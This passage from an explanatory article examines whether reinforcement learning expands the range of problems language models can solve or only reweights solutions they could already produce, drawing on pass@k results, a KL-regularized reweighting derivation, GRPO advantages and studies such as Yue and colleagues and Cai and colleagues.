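The measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. The researchers drew $n$ samples for each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of $k$ samples would include a success:

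$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

For example, if one of 1,024 samples is correct, pass@128 for that problem is 12.5 percent. The next table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model over the course of training on 2,000 math problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
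| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training quadrupled the model's first-try score on the problems it practiced, but the share it could solve in 256 tries fell slightly. The same pattern appeared in coding and in math problems with images. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

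The results of Yue and colleagues support the claim that this kind of training doesn't widen the range of problems a model can solve, but not their stronger conclusion that it narrows that range. In their comparison of six training algorithms, all six slightly beat the base model on MATH-500 with 256 tries per problem, scoring 96.4 to 97.4 against 96.2. On the new problems from the table, three were slightly ahead of the base model and three slightly behind.

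Lucky guesses are a serious problem for the AIME result. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve about 19 of the 30 problems (64 percent). Yue and colleagues removed problems that seemed easy to guess, which left 18, then read the base model's successful solutions to the hardest of these. They found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge.

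The grading may have been lenient. One of the two solutions printed as correct is for a problem about residents who own four kinds of object. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Its method is suitable, but it reaches the right answer only because the two errors happen to cancel.

The coding results are more convincing because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by chance. In one run of about 50 problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

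On the same test, Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model with two versions of it, one trained by reinforcement learning and one distilled from R1. The distilled model, however, stayed well above the base model even with many tries, which suggests that R1's solutions taught it methods the base model didn't have. But a distilled model can make several attempts and corrections within a single try, so an equal number of tries does not mean an equal amount of computing.

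Muennighoff and colleagues ran a weaker version of the test on s1's starting model. They sampled 64 answers to each question and took the most common one, but the model still scored below s1. A correct answer that appears in only three of 64 tries will usually lose that vote, so the result doesn't show that the starting model couldn't produce it.

### How a reward changes the odds

The reweighting formula that Li and Liu use shows how reinforcement learning can raise first-try scores so much without adding new solutions. To derive it for a given prompt, let $p_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of response $y$ and $R(y)$ its reward. Training looks for new probabilities $q(y)$ that maximize

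$$\sum_y q(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)},\qquad\text{with }\sum_y q(y)=1.$$

The second term is the same kind of penalty as in InstructGPT's objective, with the base model as the reference. To enforce the condition that probabilities sum to one, add a multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ to zero:

$$R(y)-\beta\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}+1\right]-\lambda=0.$$

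Solving for $q(y)$ gives

$$q(y)=p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}\,e^{-1-\lambda/\beta}.$$

The last factor is the same for every response, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times $e^{R(y)/\beta}$.

Suppose the base model gives a correct answer with probability 0.001. Its chance of at least one correct answer in 1,000 tries is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63 percent. Now let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with $\beta=0.1$. The correct answer's weight becomes $0.001\times e^{10}$, about 22.03, while the wrong answers keep a total weight of 0.999. The chance of a correct answer on a single try is then $22.03/23.03$, or about 96 percent.

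The formula describes an ideal result, and actual training can fall well short of it because the model learns only from solutions it happens to sample. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain the problem for GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and solution $i$, with reward $r_i$, affects training in proportion to

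$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one solution in eight is correct, its $A_i$ is 2.65 and each of the others has an $A_i$ of −0.38, so training makes the correct one more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a success rate of 0.001, a group of eight contains a correct solution less than 1 percent of the time, so the jump to 96 percent in the example above might take a very long time or never happen.

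The base model matters a lot for R1. DeepSeek trained an earlier version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that this worked because DeepSeek's base model was already a decent guesser. The article adds that the base model's pretraining text may have included output from other companies' models. If so, it may have learned some of its reasoning from them.

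### What counts as reachable

Li and Liu distinguish between training that reweights outputs a model can already produce and training that lets it produce new ones. Taken literally, the second kind could almost never occur, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible token and therefore to every text, including a correct solution to any problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program choosing tokens at random would write a correct proof, given an astronomical number of tries.

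"Reachable" therefore has to mean reachable within a budget, such as 256 tries. An output needs a probability of about $3/k$ to have a 95 percent chance of appearing in $k$ tries, or 1.2 percent for 256 tries and 0.3 percent for 1,024. A correct answer with a probability of 0.1 percent would probably not appear in 256 tries but probably would in 3,000, so whether training counts as creating an ability or eliciting it can depend on the number of tries. Li and Liu accept this and add that reach also depends on the sampling method and the criterion for success.

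The outputs also have to be a class, such as all correct solutions to a problem, because any particular 1,000-word solution is too improbable to find with any practical number of samples.

Some solutions are out of reach because they require many unlikely steps in a row. If a model gets each of ten steps right one time in ten, it completes all ten once in 10 billion tries. But if something checks each step and lets the model retry only that one, it needs about 100 single-step attempts in total. Li and Liu argue that search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps can help a model reach more solutions in this way. Qu's composition-limited models, which could do every step but hardly ever combined them, are a simple case.

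Imitation can also extend a model's reach if the solutions come from a stronger model, as they did for s1 and the distilled models.

### Solutions that appear only after training

Other researchers have found cases where reinforcement learning seems to do more than reweight. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) confirms Yue and colleagues' pattern on AIME, where the base model catches up with a trained 7-billion-parameter model as the number of tries grows. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out an arrangement from a list of clues, training extended what both a 7- and a 32-billion-parameter model could solve. These puzzles are probably rarer than math and code in pretraining text, so the base models had fewer examples to learn from. The researchers also warn that pass@k is sensitive to the sampling settings.

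Longer training can also help. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), most of the early gain came from learning the answer format. When the researchers restarted training from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent even when scored without regard to format. This is a real improvement in reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model was previously unable to solve the new problems. In a separate check of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers took 29 grade-school problems that it got right after training but wrong before, when it always chose the most probable token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries, and 23.5 percent of its single tries succeeded.

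More attempts per problem during training may keep a model from losing solutions it already had. *BroRL* (2025) argues that training with few attempts per problem can lower the probability of correct solutions the model didn't sample, and that more attempts reduce this risk. In a simulation, enough attempts eliminated such losses. Yue and colleagues had tried increasing the number from eight to 32, which helped slightly when the model was allowed many tries in testing, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

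Cai and colleagues report the largest increase in the range of problems that models can solve. Their method first gives a model 256 tries at each training problem to find those at or just beyond its limit. It tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these and applies reinforcement learning, then repeats the whole cycle three times. Across five models, this raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the originals had failed in all 256 tries, but failed 38 that the originals had solved.

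Some of the 538 failures may not reflect a lack of ability. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from a later R1, accounts for 161 of them. It scored only 15.2 percent on MATH-500 before this training, though the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 83.9 percent in DeepSeek's tests. A score that low suggests that the software cut the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions short or could not read its answers. Training may have helped partly by making the model finish in time.

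The gain is also hard to attribute to reinforcement learning, because each model saw some of the teacher's solutions. There were only about 60 per model, but the ordinary reinforcement learning in the comparison used none. The result is better evidence that a few outside solutions can extend what a model can do than that rewards alone can.
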